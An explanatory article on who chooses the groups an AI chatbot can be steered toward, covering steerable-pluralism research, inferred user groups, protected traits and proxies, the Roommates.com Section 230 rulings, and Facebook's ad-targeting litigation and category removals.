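# Who decides which groups an AI can be steered toward

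## What it means to steer an AI toward a group, and who can make the choice

A language model is a program that responds to text with text, and chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on one. Companies train these models on enormous amounts of human writing, so a model can usually reproduce the arguments and vocabulary of many kinds of people. Steering a model means changing its answers to reflect or suit a chosen group or set of values. This can be done through instructions, training or stored information about the user. A teacher might ask for a Marxist reading of a novel, a hospital might set its chatbot to address elderly patients, and a shopping assistant might tailor its advice using stored information about a customer.

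A model's default, the way it behaves when no one has steered it, is not neutral between groups. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which the answers of many models leaned male, white, American, liberal and wealthy. People who do not share those leanings have a reason to want steering, and someone then has to decide which groups the product will offer them. Roommate-matching websites and platforms that sold targeted advertising also had to choose the categories in their menus, and courts were judging those choices long before ChatGPT existed.

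### Speaking as a group, speaking to it, and adapting to the user's own

Take one request, an explanation of the abortion debate, and one group, Catholics.

A user can ask the model to explain the abortion debate as a Catholic would. The model then answers from a Catholic viewpoint, so it might start from the claim that life begins at conception and rebut the opposing case. This is speaking as a group, and it fails when Catholics would not recognize the answer as their own view.

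The user can instead ask for an explanation written for Catholic readers. That answer might set out both sides in full, but use familiar examples and not explain what an encyclical is. Tailoring means writing a message to suit its recipients' known or presumed traits. It is as useful to a teacher as to a campaigner who wants the arguments most likely to change Catholics' minds.

Suppose a user types only "explain the abortion debate", and the system has a note from an earlier conversation about preparing a child for confirmation. If the note changes the answer, the model has adapted to what it assumes is the user's group. The user didn't specify a viewpoint or an audience, and may never learn that someone else would have got a different answer. That assumption may also be wrong, since the user could be an atheist married to a Catholic.

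Researchers draw these distinctions differently. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (2024), a survey of work on large language models (LLMs), separates role-playing, where the persona belongs to the model, from personalization, where it belongs to the user. Speaking to a third party fits neither category very well. Sorensen and colleagues list all three as ways to steer a model: predicting how a group would answer, learning a representation of an individual user, and rewriting responses for specific audiences. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, count personalization as a form of steering toward a perspective. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat it as a related but separate field, arguing that predicting what one user likes does not show that a system represents disagreement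 in a population.

This is partly a dispute about words, but the people affected also differ in what they know. Someone who asks for a Catholic viewpoint knows which group the AI is being steered toward. A person reading a tailored message, or a user whose group the system has guessed, often does not.

### The definition, and the set it takes as given

*Position* is an attempt to say what it would mean for an AI system to serve people who disagree. One of its proposals is steerable pluralism, the aim of building a model that can faithfully represent any one of a set of perspectives on request. (Its two alternatives are a model that lays out every reasonable answer at once, and a model that gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.)

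The formal definition starts with a set A of attributes, which can be groups with a shared culture, schools of political or philosophical thought, or particular values. A model M is steerably pluralistic with respect to A if, for a query x and an attribute a in A, the output M(x, a) faithfully reflects a, meaning that it is consistent with a or follows from it. In the example above, x is the request to explain the abortion debate and a is "Catholic".

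An answer can represent a group "faithfully" in more than one sense. Catholic doctrine condemns abortion, but many American Catholics want it to stay legal, so an answer that follows the Church's teaching could misrepresent many of its members. Researchers who need a score have to pick one standard. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) gives a model a survey question and a demographic group, and the model must choose the answer that most of the group's respondents chose. This standard leaves out the views of members who answered differently.

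Wu and Bodhwani add a check against a model that reacts to a group's name without getting any closer to the group. Let D measure the distance between two patterns of answers:

Δ = D(default model, group) − D(steered model, group)

A positive Δ means that steering moved the model's answers closer to the group's. In an invented example, 70 percent of a group says yes to a question, the default model says yes 40 percent of the time, and the steered model says yes 95 percent of the time. Steering moved the model by 55 points but only reduced its distance from the group from 30 points to 25, because the model overshot and exaggerated the group's view.

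This definition takes A, the set of attributes, as given. A company whose set contains only "Democrat" and "Republican" can fully satisfy it without letting anyone steer the model toward libertarian views. A shorter list makes the definition easier to satisfy. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that somebody must decide which attributes are acceptable, suggest hate speech as one that might be excluded, and warn that the selection may be subjective or arbitrary. They favor systems that people can align to many attributes "within an acceptable range", but leave open who sets that range. Ziems and colleagues also worry that a method meant to widen the range of views still treats only some as acceptable, and may silence marginal views outside that range.

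### Prompting, fine-tuning and memory

Who can fix A depends partly on who has access to the machinery.

Prompting means placing instructions in the text that a model reads before it answers. The instructions can come from the user or from the deployer, which is the company or other body that uses a model made by another or builds a product on it. Deployers usually put their instructions in a "system prompt" that users do not see. *PRISM-X* (2026), a set of experiments on personalized chatbots, includes a system prompt with an instruction to tailor tone and content and a slot for the user's demographic information, so filling in the slot is enough to steer the model toward a group.

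Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as answers that members of some group preferred. It changes the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so the effect lasts without further instructions. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, note that fine-tuning generally works better than prompting, but that users often lack the computing power or parameter access it requires. Ordinary users can therefore prompt a model to answer like members of a group, but fine-tuning it to do so is mostly left to its maker or deployer.

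Memory stores facts or summaries from past conversations and inserts them into the prompt of a later one. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalized models affect people over time, inserted conversation summaries for some participants and descriptions drawn from survey answers for others. Memory is technically a kind of prompting, but the user does not write the text each time and may have forgotten what is in it.

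### Four places where someone fixes the set

The data set the first limit on which groups an AI can be steered toward. OpinionQA, a common test of group steering, pairs 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel with demographic groups to make about 91,000 combinations. A group that the survey did not record, however large, cannot be a target in that test. Training has the same limit. Wu and Bodhwani point out that no training method can recover options that respondents were never offered or repair a group that someone mislabeled. The people who make these choices can be hard to identify. Ziems and colleagues observe that a project manager or client, rather than the annotators who rate a model's answers, often chooses which values to favor.

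The second place is a product's menu. A group option is a setting, menu entry or permitted instruction that steers a product toward a named group. When the option is in a menu, whoever designed the menu wrote it. This version of A is the easiest to inspect, because anyone with an account can read the list.

Users who type instructions can choose from a far larger set of groups, since they can name any group they can describe. Policy, meaning the rules on what the model should agree to do, narrows that set. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced a version of the company's published rules for its models, describes an approach in which no idea is inherently off limits for discussion short of significant harm.

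Lastly, a system can infer a group, in effect assigning a user to it from behavior or past conversations without the user choosing it. Nobody needs to have written the group down. Researchers look for such groups by varying cues about the user and holding everything else constant. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses matched five-turn dialogues on identical topics, which differ only in cues such as foods, hobbies and cultural references. Neither the cued nor the neutral dialogues name the demographic, so a systematic difference in the replies suggests that the cues caused it. The audit tests only three races (Black, Asian and white), two genders and four age bands, so it would not reveal a model that treats Catholics differently.

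Some evidence suggests that models rely on group stereotypes when they try to infer what an individual wants. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tests whether models can work out a user's unstated preferences from past conversations. Leading models were right 48.9 percent of the time when the preference fitted a common stereotype and 33.0 percent when it ran against one. The reported margins are five to six points on each figure, so the gap is unlikely to be noise. A company that intends to adapt its model to individuals may therefore end up adapting it to groups. Designers have some influence over this. The system prompts in *Tailored to you*, for example, instructed the model to use the information provided and not to speculate further about the participant.

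ChatGPT shows how much the four sets can differ within one product. OpenAI lists the options in its personality menu as Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. These are all styles rather than social groups. Yet a user can ask for the Catholic case against abortion, or describe a role and preferences in the "custom instructions" that apply across chats. A saved memory, such as a preference for serious and professional replies, can also override the menu.

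ChatGPT also assigns some users to a teenage group, which is not an option in any personality menu. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the general topics of conversation, the times of day the person uses it and the age of the account. It can do this even if the user has already given a date of birth. Accounts placed in the teenage group get extra safeguards, including less graphic violence and less sexual or romantic roleplay, and see no advertising. An adult placed there by mistake can leave the group by sending a selfie or an identity document to an outside verification company. Protecting children is one of the best reasons to infer a user's group, but even here the user has to correct the system's mistakes.

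Training data is another limit. If someone asks ChatGPT to speak as a member of a small religious community that has published almost nothing, policy may well allow the request. The model will answer, but it may have little information about the community to base its answer on.

### Traits that the law singles out

Attributes differ in legal standing. The law forbids certain kinds of discrimination based on traits known as protected characteristics. The US Fair Housing Act, for example, covers race, color, religion, sex, disability, national origin and family status. European law restricts the use of special-category data, which are personal data revealing traits such as ethnicity, religion, political opinion, health or sexual orientation.

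The two ideas overlap only partly, because anti-discrimination law concerns how one party treats another, while data law concerns what an organization may do with information. Both cover religion. Political opinion is special-category data in Europe, but the Fair Housing Act does not mention it. For a company that sells one product worldwide, the label "Catholic" could therefore raise questions under both kinds of law and "Republican" under only one, depending on where the user lives and what the product does with the label.

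Removing a group's label does not always prevent steering toward that group, because a proxy can replace the label. A proxy is an apparently neutral category that picks out much the same people as a removed or forbidden one. A landlord who may not select tenants by race can select by postal code, and a chatbot company that deletes "Catholic" can keep "parents with children at parochial school". A system that infers groups can find proxies, such as foods and hobbies, without anyone looking for them.

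### Who could decide

At least six parties could fix the set, and there is something to be said for each:

- The model maker trains the model, so it is best placed to set limits that hold in every product built on it.
- The deployer knows the setting, and a Catholic school and a family-planning clinic can have good reasons to want different things from one model.
- The user knows what the answer is for, and which groups he or she actually belongs to.
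- The legislator can bind every company at once, and voters can remove a legislator who chooses badly.
- The group itself can tell a likeness from a caricature, and its members suffer when the likeness is bad.
- The wider public includes people who never touch the product but live with its effects, for example when tailored messages sway a vote.

The group's claim is hard to act on. Some groups may not want to be in the set at all. Ziems and colleagues argue for respecting a group's right to opt out of representation entirely, noting that many communities, particularly Indigenous ones, do not want developers to collect their data and opinions for training. Members of a group also seldom all agree. Bishops and parishioners, for example, could disagree about whether a chatbot should speak as a Catholic and what it should then say on abortion.

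OpenAI seems uneasy about the model maker's claim to make this choice. It writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that if it decided which instructions its models obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Under its arrangement, as summarized in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. So a user who picks "Candid" has made a real choice, but from a list of seven options that OpenAI wrote.

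## Roommates.com: who is responsible for a menu of identity categories

Roommates.com matched people who had a spare room with people who needed one. Users had to fill in a profile before they could search or post listings. The profile asked their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and they chose their answers from menus the company wrote. Someone offering a room, for example, had to say whether "Straight male(s)", "Gay male(s)", "Straight female(s)" or "Lesbian(s)" already lived there. The site used the answers to decide which listings each person saw. A separate page at the end had a blank box for "Additional Comments".

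Two fair housing organizations in California sued Roommates.com in 2003, arguing that it was a housing broker doing online what brokers may not do in person. The company replied that each user's action put the profile online. The case took about eight years, and much of it concerned whose statement it is when a company writes the categories and a user picks one. Any product with group options raises the same question.

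### A shield for other people's words

Roommates.com relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law. Congress passed Section 230 in response to a New York ruling that held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's libelous message-board post. The court reasoned that Prodigy was acting as a publisher because it deleted some offensive messages. CompuServe, a competitor that did not review posts before they appeared, had escaped liability in a similar case. Together, the rulings made it legally safer for a company not to moderate its message boards.

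Section 230 removed that incentive. Courts may not treat a website as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a user libels a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue the user but not Facebook. This protection does not cover a company's own content, which includes anything the company is "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing. A website can therefore be protected for one part of a page but not another. Congress did not define "develop", and most of the argument about Roommates.com was over what that word meant.

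### Why the menu lost the shield and the comment box kept it

The trial judge thought Section 230 protected the site and dismissed the federal claims. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, then heard the case en banc, with eleven judges instead of the usual three. Eight of them sided mostly with the housing organizations. In the majority opinion, *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com* (2008), Chief Judge Alex Kozinski analyzed the site's functions one at a time.

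Roommates.com had written the questions, so they were its own content and Section 230 did not apply to them. Kozinski compared the site to a real estate broker, who may not ask about a buyer's race, and reasoned that a question that is unlawful in person is also unlawful online. He left the trial court to decide whether the site's questions were unlawful.

Responsibility for the answers was harder to decide, because users gave them. Kozinski accepted that users were content providers, but the statute's phrase "in part" allows the same content to have more than one provider. He held that the company had helped develop the answers by requiring users to give them and by supplying a short list of permitted answers.

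The filter failed for a related reason. A subscriber who had picked "Gay male" got no email about a room whose owner accepted only straight men, straight women and lesbians. Parents got no notice of rooms marked "no children". The company had selected these criteria, and its system hid the listings. (Housing lawyers call this "steering", an older sense of the word than the one used for AI models: a broker steers clients by showing them only some homes because of their race or religion.)

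Almost any website could be said to "develop" information by sorting it, so Kozinski asked whether the site "contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the conduct". A search engine does not when someone searches for "white roommate", because it is a neutral tool. A dating site can have menus for race and religion, because people may lawfully choose whom to date on those grounds. An editor keeps immunity after correcting the spelling in a user's message, but loses it by deleting the word "not" from "did not steal the artwork".

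Users wrote far uglier things in the comment box than anything in the menus. One wrote "NOT looking for black muslims", and another preferred white men. The company was still immune for all of it. It had asked only for a paragraph or two about the user and the roommate they wanted, gave no guidance on what to include, and published the result unedited. It could not have told the unlawful preferences from the lawful ones without reading every essay. The housing organizations argued that the earlier questions nudged users toward stating more preferences of the same kind. Kozinski thought this encouragement extremely weak, and added that close cases should be decided in the website's favor. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, explained the distinction by comparing the site with Craigslist, saying that a site is immune if it simply takes people's ads and lets others search the text, but not if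 it asks for forbidden preferences.

So the company's legal protection depended on who had framed the category, and hardly at all on how offensive the content was. None of the disputed questions were about race, and the openly stated racial preferences were all in the part of the site for which the company was not liable.

### The case for protecting the menu

Judge Margaret McKeown, joined by two colleagues, conceded that the bare questions might fall outside Section 230. She would have protected the rest.

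She objected mainly to the order of the reasoning. A court is supposed to decide whether a site is immune before it may consider liability at all, yet the majority made immunity depend on whether the site contributed to something unlawful. No court had found the questionnaire unlawful. She thought the Fair Housing Act might well let an observant Jew look for a home with a kosher kitchen, or a religious woman avoid living with a man. Kozinski answered that losing immunity does not make a company liable, and that the site could still argue on remand that it had broken no law.

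McKeown also argued that a menu is only a form for users to fill in. The user who picks "Gay male" supplies that fact, just as the user who picks a city supplies the city. If asking for a user's sex is "development", so is asking for a location, and millions of websites ask for both. Section 230 expressly covers providers of tools that "filter", "screen", "choose" and "organize" content, which fairly describes a roommate search. Kozinski's best reply was that Congress wrote "creation or development", and on her reading "development" would add nothing to "creation".

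The two opinions differed even on the facts. Kozinski described a site that forced users to state preferences about roommates, while McKeown described that step as optional, with every option included if the user selected nothing. This matters because much of the majority's reasoning rests on users being forced to answer. McKeown also worried that a website's focus on a particular group, such as Christians, Muslims, gay people or disabled veterans, might itself count as a contribution.

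### How the site won

Back in the trial court, the housing organizations won. The judge found that the site had violated federal and California housing law, ordered it to stop, and awarded the organizations $494,714.40 in attorney's fees. The company appealed, and Kozinski again wrote the opinion.

The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommate.com* (2012) depended on the meaning of "dwelling" in the Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination in the sale or rental of a dwelling. Judge Kozinski wrote that if the Act covered shared homes, the site had quite clearly violated it. But he read "dwelling" as an independent living unit, so that the Act would "stop" at "the front door". He admitted that a broader reading was possible, but said it would raise doubts under the Constitution, which protects the freedom to choose intimate relationships. Many women want to live only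 with women because roommates see each other undressed and have access to each other's belongings while they sleep. In 2010 the federal housing department had itself dismissed a complaint against a woman who advertised on her church bulletin board for a "female christian roommate".

Because choosing a roommate by sex, sexual orientation or family status was lawful, helping people do so was lawful too. The panel read California's housing law the same way, with Judge Sandra Ikuta dissenting on that point, and ordered judgment for the site.

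McKeown's worry about prejudging the merits seems more justified in hindsight, because the company lost its Section 230 immunity for contributing to an illegality that turned out not to exist. The 2008 test survived because the later ruling concerned housing law, not Section 230. Together, the rulings treat who created a category and whether the law forbids using it for a particular purpose as separate questions. The roommate defense would not have covered the same menu on a site where landlords rent out whole apartments.

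### Facebook's menus for advertisers

Two 2023 decisions applied the Roommates.com reasoning to advertising. Facebook let advertisers choose which categories of users to include in or exclude from an ad's audience. Rosemarie Vargas, a disabled Hispanic single mother in New York, was looking for an apartment and suspected that housing advertisers were excluding people like her. According to her complaint, she and a white friend sat side by side and ran the same search on Facebook, and the friend saw more housing ads in the areas Vargas preferred.

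The trial judge dismissed the case. MediaPost's *Meta Must Face Discrimination Claims Over Former Ad-Targeting Options* reports that he considered use of the ad-targeting tools "neither mandated nor inherently discriminatory". Two of three appeals judges disagreed in the Ninth Circuit's *Vargas v. Facebook* (2023). Facebook had created the categories, assigned users to them, and given housing advertisers drop-down menus for excluding users by category.

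Facebook pointed to three differences from Roommates.com. First, it inferred many of its users' traits from their behavior instead of making users declare them all. The majority thought this made Facebook more of a developer, because its algorithms could place people in categories they had never meant to reveal. Second, Facebook did not force any advertiser to discriminate. The judges called this a weak distinction at most, because Roommates.com did not force its users to discriminate either, since they could pick "Straight or gay". Third, the tools were open to all advertisers, most of whom could lawfully use them. The judges conceded that this was a real difference, but Facebook had promoted the tools to housing businesses with success stories from their own industry. In the judges' view, a discriminatory tool knowingly offered to those businesses did not become neutral because others could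 use it too.

This goes further than the 2008 ruling, which relied heavily on compulsion. Goldman, in *Uh-Oh, the Ninth Circuit Is Messing Again With Its Roommates Ruling*, objected that Facebook now seemed to lose its immunity by offering the options, even if no advertiser had selected them. The objection is fair, but the ruling's reach is limited because it is unpublished and does not bind later panels, and because the judges had to assume that the complaint was true. The third judge would have dismissed the case because Vargas had not identified any housing ad that an advertiser's choice had kept from her.

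Samantha Liapes, who was 48 and had no life insurance, sued Facebook under California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which forbids businesses to discriminate intentionally among customers. She identified life insurance ads that she alleged Facebook had not shown her because advertisers had limited one to people aged 25 to 45 and the others to men. Facebook required every advertiser to set an age range and a gender, but the default was all adults of all genders. Facebook argued that such a tool was neutral.

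In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), the California Court of Appeal let Liapes's case proceed. Facebook's default audience was inclusive, but this did not help the company much because its training program advised advertisers to narrow the audience, suggesting for example that a business with mostly female customers "reach women and exclude men". Liapes also alleged that Facebook's own delivery algorithm used age and gender even when an advertiser had excluded no one. The court therefore rejected Section 230 immunity for both the menu of targeting options and the delivery algorithm. Goldman (2023), in *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting*, called the result "shocking" because it could reach every ad network that targets by age or gender, and because insurers routinely price by both.

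### The courts pull back, and the judges object

In 2026 courts limited this line of reasoning in two ways. The plaintiffs in Bouck v. Meta lost money on a Chinese penny stock after scammers reached them through ads on Facebook and Instagram. They argued that the scammers had targeted them because of their race or national origin. The federal trial court in Northern California held that this did not violate the Unruh Act, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026). Liapes had complained about not being shown ads, while these plaintiffs complained about ads they were shown. The court refused to read the Liapes decision as a general ban on targeting by protected characteristics. By this reasoning, an ad campaign that is lawful toward the people it reaches could still be unlawful toward those it excludes.

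The other limit concerns recommendation algorithms. Rohingya refugees from Myanmar sued Facebook's owner, Meta, alleging that an algorithm that promoted engaging posts had spread incitement against them. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred the claims. The judges compared Facebook's posting tools to the blank boxes of the earlier cases, because Meta had not told users what to write. They also found that the refugees had not plausibly alleged that the algorithm treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from any others.

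All three judges nevertheless wrote or joined opinions saying that their court had interpreted immunity under Section 230 too broadly. Judge Marsha Berzon argued that a recommendation is a message from the company itself. She favored the approach of another appeals court, which held in Anderson v. TikTok (2024) that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression and so fell outside Section 230. Judge Ryan Nelson thought a case about personalized algorithms would be a better occasion than this one to change course. The appeals courts now disagree, most of all about systems that select content to suit each user.

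### When the model writes the answer

A chatbot setting labeled "answer as a Catholic" resembles the Roommates.com menu because in both cases the company wrote the options. If a user types "answer as a Catholic would" instead, that is closer to a subscriber writing in the site's blank box. Under the 2008 reasoning, the company might be responsible for the menu but not for what users type.

The analogy fails when a model writes the discriminatory text. The subscriber who wrote "NOT looking for black muslims" composed those words, and Roommates.com displayed them. If a chatbot fulfills a landlord's request for an apartment ad telling Black Muslims not to apply, the landlord supplies the preference but the model writes the ad. The chatbot's maker could say that it offered a general tool, like the search engine in Kozinski's example. But that search engine found other people's pages, whereas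 a model composes new sentences, and a company loses Section 230 immunity for content it is even partly responsible for creating.

No court seems to have settled whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's output. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's survey from August, still called it an issue of first impression. Most of the available opinion is against protection. GZERO Media's *Section 230 Won't Be a Savior for Generative AI* reports that many legal experts regard a chatbot's output as the company's own speech, and that Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at an oral argument that Section 230 would not protect it. Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, also opposed extending it to chatbots, according to Brown Political Review's *Section 230 Is Not Fit for AI*. Neither Gorsuch's remark nor the view Cox and Wyden gave 27 years after writing the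 law binds a court. Perhaps more telling, an expert told Fortune (2025) that the chatbot company Character.AI had not invoked Section 230 in a case against it.

The closest ruling is another part of Bouck. Meta offers advertisers AI tools that improve their ads, and the plaintiffs alleged that these tools had helped produce the fraudulent ones. The judge, Richard Seeborg, denied Meta the shield on the assumption that its tools had "literally generat[ed]" the images and text, according to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026). On the same day he granted Meta the shield in a parallel case, Suddeth, whose plaintiffs had complained only that its algorithms amplified the ads. He described the targeting tools as "content neutral on their own", according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk*. Bouck is weak authority, however, because Seeborg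 had not tested the allegations and his ruling binds no other court. By June he had dismissed the case because federal securities law displaced the claims, as Goldman notes.

A company can keep its protection when it uses AI to make decisions about other people's words, such as whether to remove a user's post. Crowell & Moring also describe Ryan v. X Corp. (2024), in which the same trial court let X keep its protection even though X used generative AI to moderate posts.

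If Section 230 does not cover generated text, the difference between a menu and a typed instruction matters less for immunity than it did in 2008, but it could still matter for fault. The California court inferred intent partly from Facebook's advice to advertisers, and a company that puts a group in a menu and recommends it has done more to encourage its use than one whose model complies with a typed request.

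A plaintiff would also have to show that the AI's answer broke a law, which the housing organizations failed to do in 2012. Explaining abortion from a Catholic viewpoint is not the sale or rental of a dwelling, and it is hard to see which anti-discrimination statute would forbid it. A letting agency would be in serious legal trouble if its chatbot showed fewer apartments to users with children, because the chatbot would be filtering listings as Roommates.com did, but for whole apartments rather than rooms in shared homes.

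That chatbot might infer that a user has children from a question about nearby schools, without ever asking. The agency could not then say that the user had picked the category from a menu or typed it into a box. Vargas suggests that inferring a trait makes a company more responsible for the category. A decision in Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* supports this. A court denied Section 230 protection to LiveRamp, which runs a marketplace for personal data, because LiveRamp was itself a content provider of the dossiers it sold.

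## Facebook's ad-targeting categories, 2016 to 2026

By the time the courts ruled on Vargas's and Liapes's complaints in 2023, Facebook had been cutting back its advertising menus for seven years. Reporters embarrassed the company into some of the changes, and civil-rights groups and the federal government sued for others. Some of the later cuts came because the company decided that its own software could pick an audience better than advertisers could. (Facebook's parent company has called itself Meta since 2021.)

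### How a category came to exist

In 2016 the nonprofit news organization ProPublica gave people a tool for seeing how Facebook had categorized them, and found nearly 50,000 categories. That year it also downloaded more than 29,000 categories from Facebook's ad-buying system. They ranged from an interest in "Hungarian sausages" to households with an estimated income between $100,000 and $125,000.

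Facebook defined some of the labels itself. It began offering "ethnic affinities" in November 2014, including African-American, Asian-American and Hispanic, according to The Washington Times (2016). Facebook assigned users an affinity based on the pages and posts they had liked or engaged with, so a white user who followed enough hip-hop pages could presumably have been put in the African-American category. The company told ProPublica that affinity was not the same as race, which it did not ask its members about. But it listed the options under "Demographics", and when ProPublica asked why, Facebook said it planned to move them.

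Nobody at Facebook wrote some of the other labels. If a user typed text into a profile field such as "employer" or "field of study", software could turn it into a category and offer it to advertisers. Facebook also assigned users "interests" such as "Diabetes mellitus awareness". A spokesperson said that the company based these on activity such as liking pages and clicking on ads, but The Markup's *Facebook Says It's Dropped "Sensitive" Ad Targeting Categories* (2022) notes that it never made the process clear.

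Besides including, excluding or combining categories, an advertiser could upload a list of its customers, which Facebook matched to accounts to form a "custom audience". It could also ask for a "lookalike" audience of people who resembled those customers. Because a lookalike audience has no label, a landlord whose tenants were nearly all white might get a mostly white audience without anyone selecting a race.

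### ProPublica buys some ads

In October 2016 ProPublica bought an ad in Facebook's housing categories, targeting people who were house hunting and excluding anyone with an African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic affinity. Facebook approved it within 15 minutes. John Relman, a civil-rights lawyer, called the exclusion options "massively illegal". ProPublica later clarified that the ad did not offer a home. The purchase showed that Facebook would accept such exclusions, but it was not evidence that a landlord had used them.

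Facebook argued that excluding a group can have an innocent purpose. Steve Satterfield, a policy manager at the company, gave the example of an advertiser that excludes the Hispanic group from an English campaign and compares the results with a Spanish one. This is a reasonable use, but it does not explain why Facebook offered the option for housing ads. ProPublica contrasted Facebook with *The New York Times*, which had agreed to review its housing ads after it was successfully sued under the Fair Housing Act in 1989. The newspaper's software rejected phrases like "whites only" and flagged possible code words, such as "near churches", for a person to check.

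Two weeks later, in response to the reporting, Facebook promised to stop advertisers from using ethnicity as a filter, but only in housing, employment and credit ads, according to *Facebook tweaks race-based ad targeting policy* (2016).

ProPublica's next test, in September 2017, concerned categories that nobody at Facebook had chosen. Acting on a tip, its reporters found that advertisers could target "Jew hater", a category of 2,274 people. Facebook required a larger audience, and its system suggested adding "Second Amendment", probably because it had found a correlation between the two groups. The reporters instead added "How to burn jews" (two people) and "German Schutzstaffel" (3,194 people), the Nazi SS, which Facebook listed as an employer. The audience was still too small, so they added people interested in a German far-right party. Facebook approved the three ads, again within 15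 minutes, and they reached 5,897 people.

ProPublica wrote that an algorithm had created the categories. According to CBS News' *Facebook allowed advertisements to target "Jew haters," report says*, Facebook replied that users had typed the descriptions into their profiles and that there was "no algorithm involved". On either account, no employee had looked at the label before advertisers could buy it. Facebook's approval screen displayed "Jew hater" as the Polish word for antisemitism, which suggests that its software had linked the phrase to antisemitism and still let the ad through.

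This case combines two features that the court had treated separately in Roommates.com. Users wrote the offensive words in something like a blank box, and Facebook then turned those words into a menu. The practical harm was probably small, since the worst categories were tiny and Facebook said advertisers had not used them widely. But the company could not say that it had decided to offer them. It removed the categories and temporarily stopped selling ads based on self-reported profile information, according to Vanian (2017).

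Facebook made broader cuts in 2018. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told Congress that year that advertisers could no longer exclude ethnic groups. The company also removed about 5,000 targeting options. MediaPost's *Meta To Remove More Detailed Targeting Options Deemed 'Sensitive'* attributes the removal to the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had targeted voters in the 2016 US election. Housing litigation may also have contributed. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil-rights organization, was suing Facebook in federal court that year, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) filed its own complaint in August. Facebook also dropped an option for people interested in "diagnosis with HIV or AIDS" and said it did not create audiences based on users' medical conditions.

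### A separate process for housing, jobs and credit

For years Facebook had argued that advertisers, not the company, were responsible for obeying civil-rights law (The Markup, 2021). Its March 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance and other plaintiffs made that position harder to maintain. Advertisers had to certify that they complied with anti-discrimination law, but Facebook also had to use staff and software to vet housing, job and credit ads (Fortune, 2019). Anyone could look up housing ads, including those aimed at other people. Galen Sherwin of the American Civil Liberties Union called the settlement "a huge deal".

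The resulting rules are still strict on paper. An advertiser must declare that a campaign belongs to a "special ad category". According to Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, the advertiser then cannot choose a gender, select postal codes or exclude a location, and can choose interests only from a list that Meta has approved. In the United States, the age range is also fixed at 18 to 65 and over, and any area the advertiser selects must have a radius of at least 15 miles, which makes it harder to use a neighborhood as a proxy for race. Meta applied the process to Canada in 2020 and Europe in 2021, and widened the credit category in 2025 to cover financial products generally.

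The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), which kept the 2019 limits in force for housing ads, bars from that list options that directly describe a protected group or are "semantically or conceptually related" to one. This test has a weakness because it defines both only by an option's *name*. An option called "African American culture" clearly fails, but one with an innocuous name could pass even if nearly everyone in it were Black. Meta also made the initial judgment about each name.

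Lookalike audiences were a harder problem because they had no category names to check. Facebook agreed not to consider protected traits when building them for these ads, and renamed the modified tool "Special Ad Audience". *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that later researchers still found demographic bias in the tool's audiences. The remaining customer information had presumably worked as a proxy for those traits.

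### January 2022: which proxies survived

The special process for housing, job and credit ads did not help a user who objected to being shown ads for shoes or politicians on the basis of a presumed religion. Until 2022, US advertisers could still select "African American culture" or "LGBT community" for other kinds of ads.

In November 2021, Meta announced a wider removal: from January 19, 2022, it would withdraw targeting options on health, race or ethnicity, political affiliation, religion and sexual orientation that people might consider sensitive. *Updating Meta's Detailed Targeting options starting January 19, 2022* (Chen, 2021) gave examples including "Catholic Church", "Jewish holidays", "same-sex marriage" and "Chemotherapy". Existing campaigns could in most cases keep using the options until March 17. No court had ordered the change, but Meta made it under pressure; Chen, who wrote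 for the company, cited feedback from civil-rights experts and policymakers. Custom audiences would remain, as the privacy group EPIC noted in *Facebook to Limit Ad Targeting for 'Sensitive' Characteristics* (2021). A Catholic charity that could no longer select "Catholic Church" could therefore still reach people who had engaged with its own page.

The Markup, a news organization that investigates technology, tested the removal. Its reporters began collecting potentially sensitive options in late October 2021, before the change, using data from a panel of Facebook users. They then typed those options into Facebook's ad tools and recorded what else the tools recommended. For some pairs they used Facebook's audience estimates to calculate how many people the two options had in common. At the end of January they checked which ones were gone. The Markup's *Facebook Promised to Remove "Sensitive"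 Ads. Here's What It Left Behind* gives these examples:

| Option Facebook removed | Option still available | Overlap measured |
|---|---|---|
| BET (Black Entertainment Television) | BET Hip Hop Awards | 99 percent |
| Fox News Channel | Judge Jeanine Piro, a Fox personality | 86 percent of users tagged with Piro also had the Fox tag |
| Gay pride | RuPaul's Drag Race | More than 13 million users in common |
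| Hispanic culture | Spanish language | Not reported |
| Tea Party Patriots | The Tea Party | Not reported |
| Diabetes mellitus awareness | Sugar substitute | Not reported |

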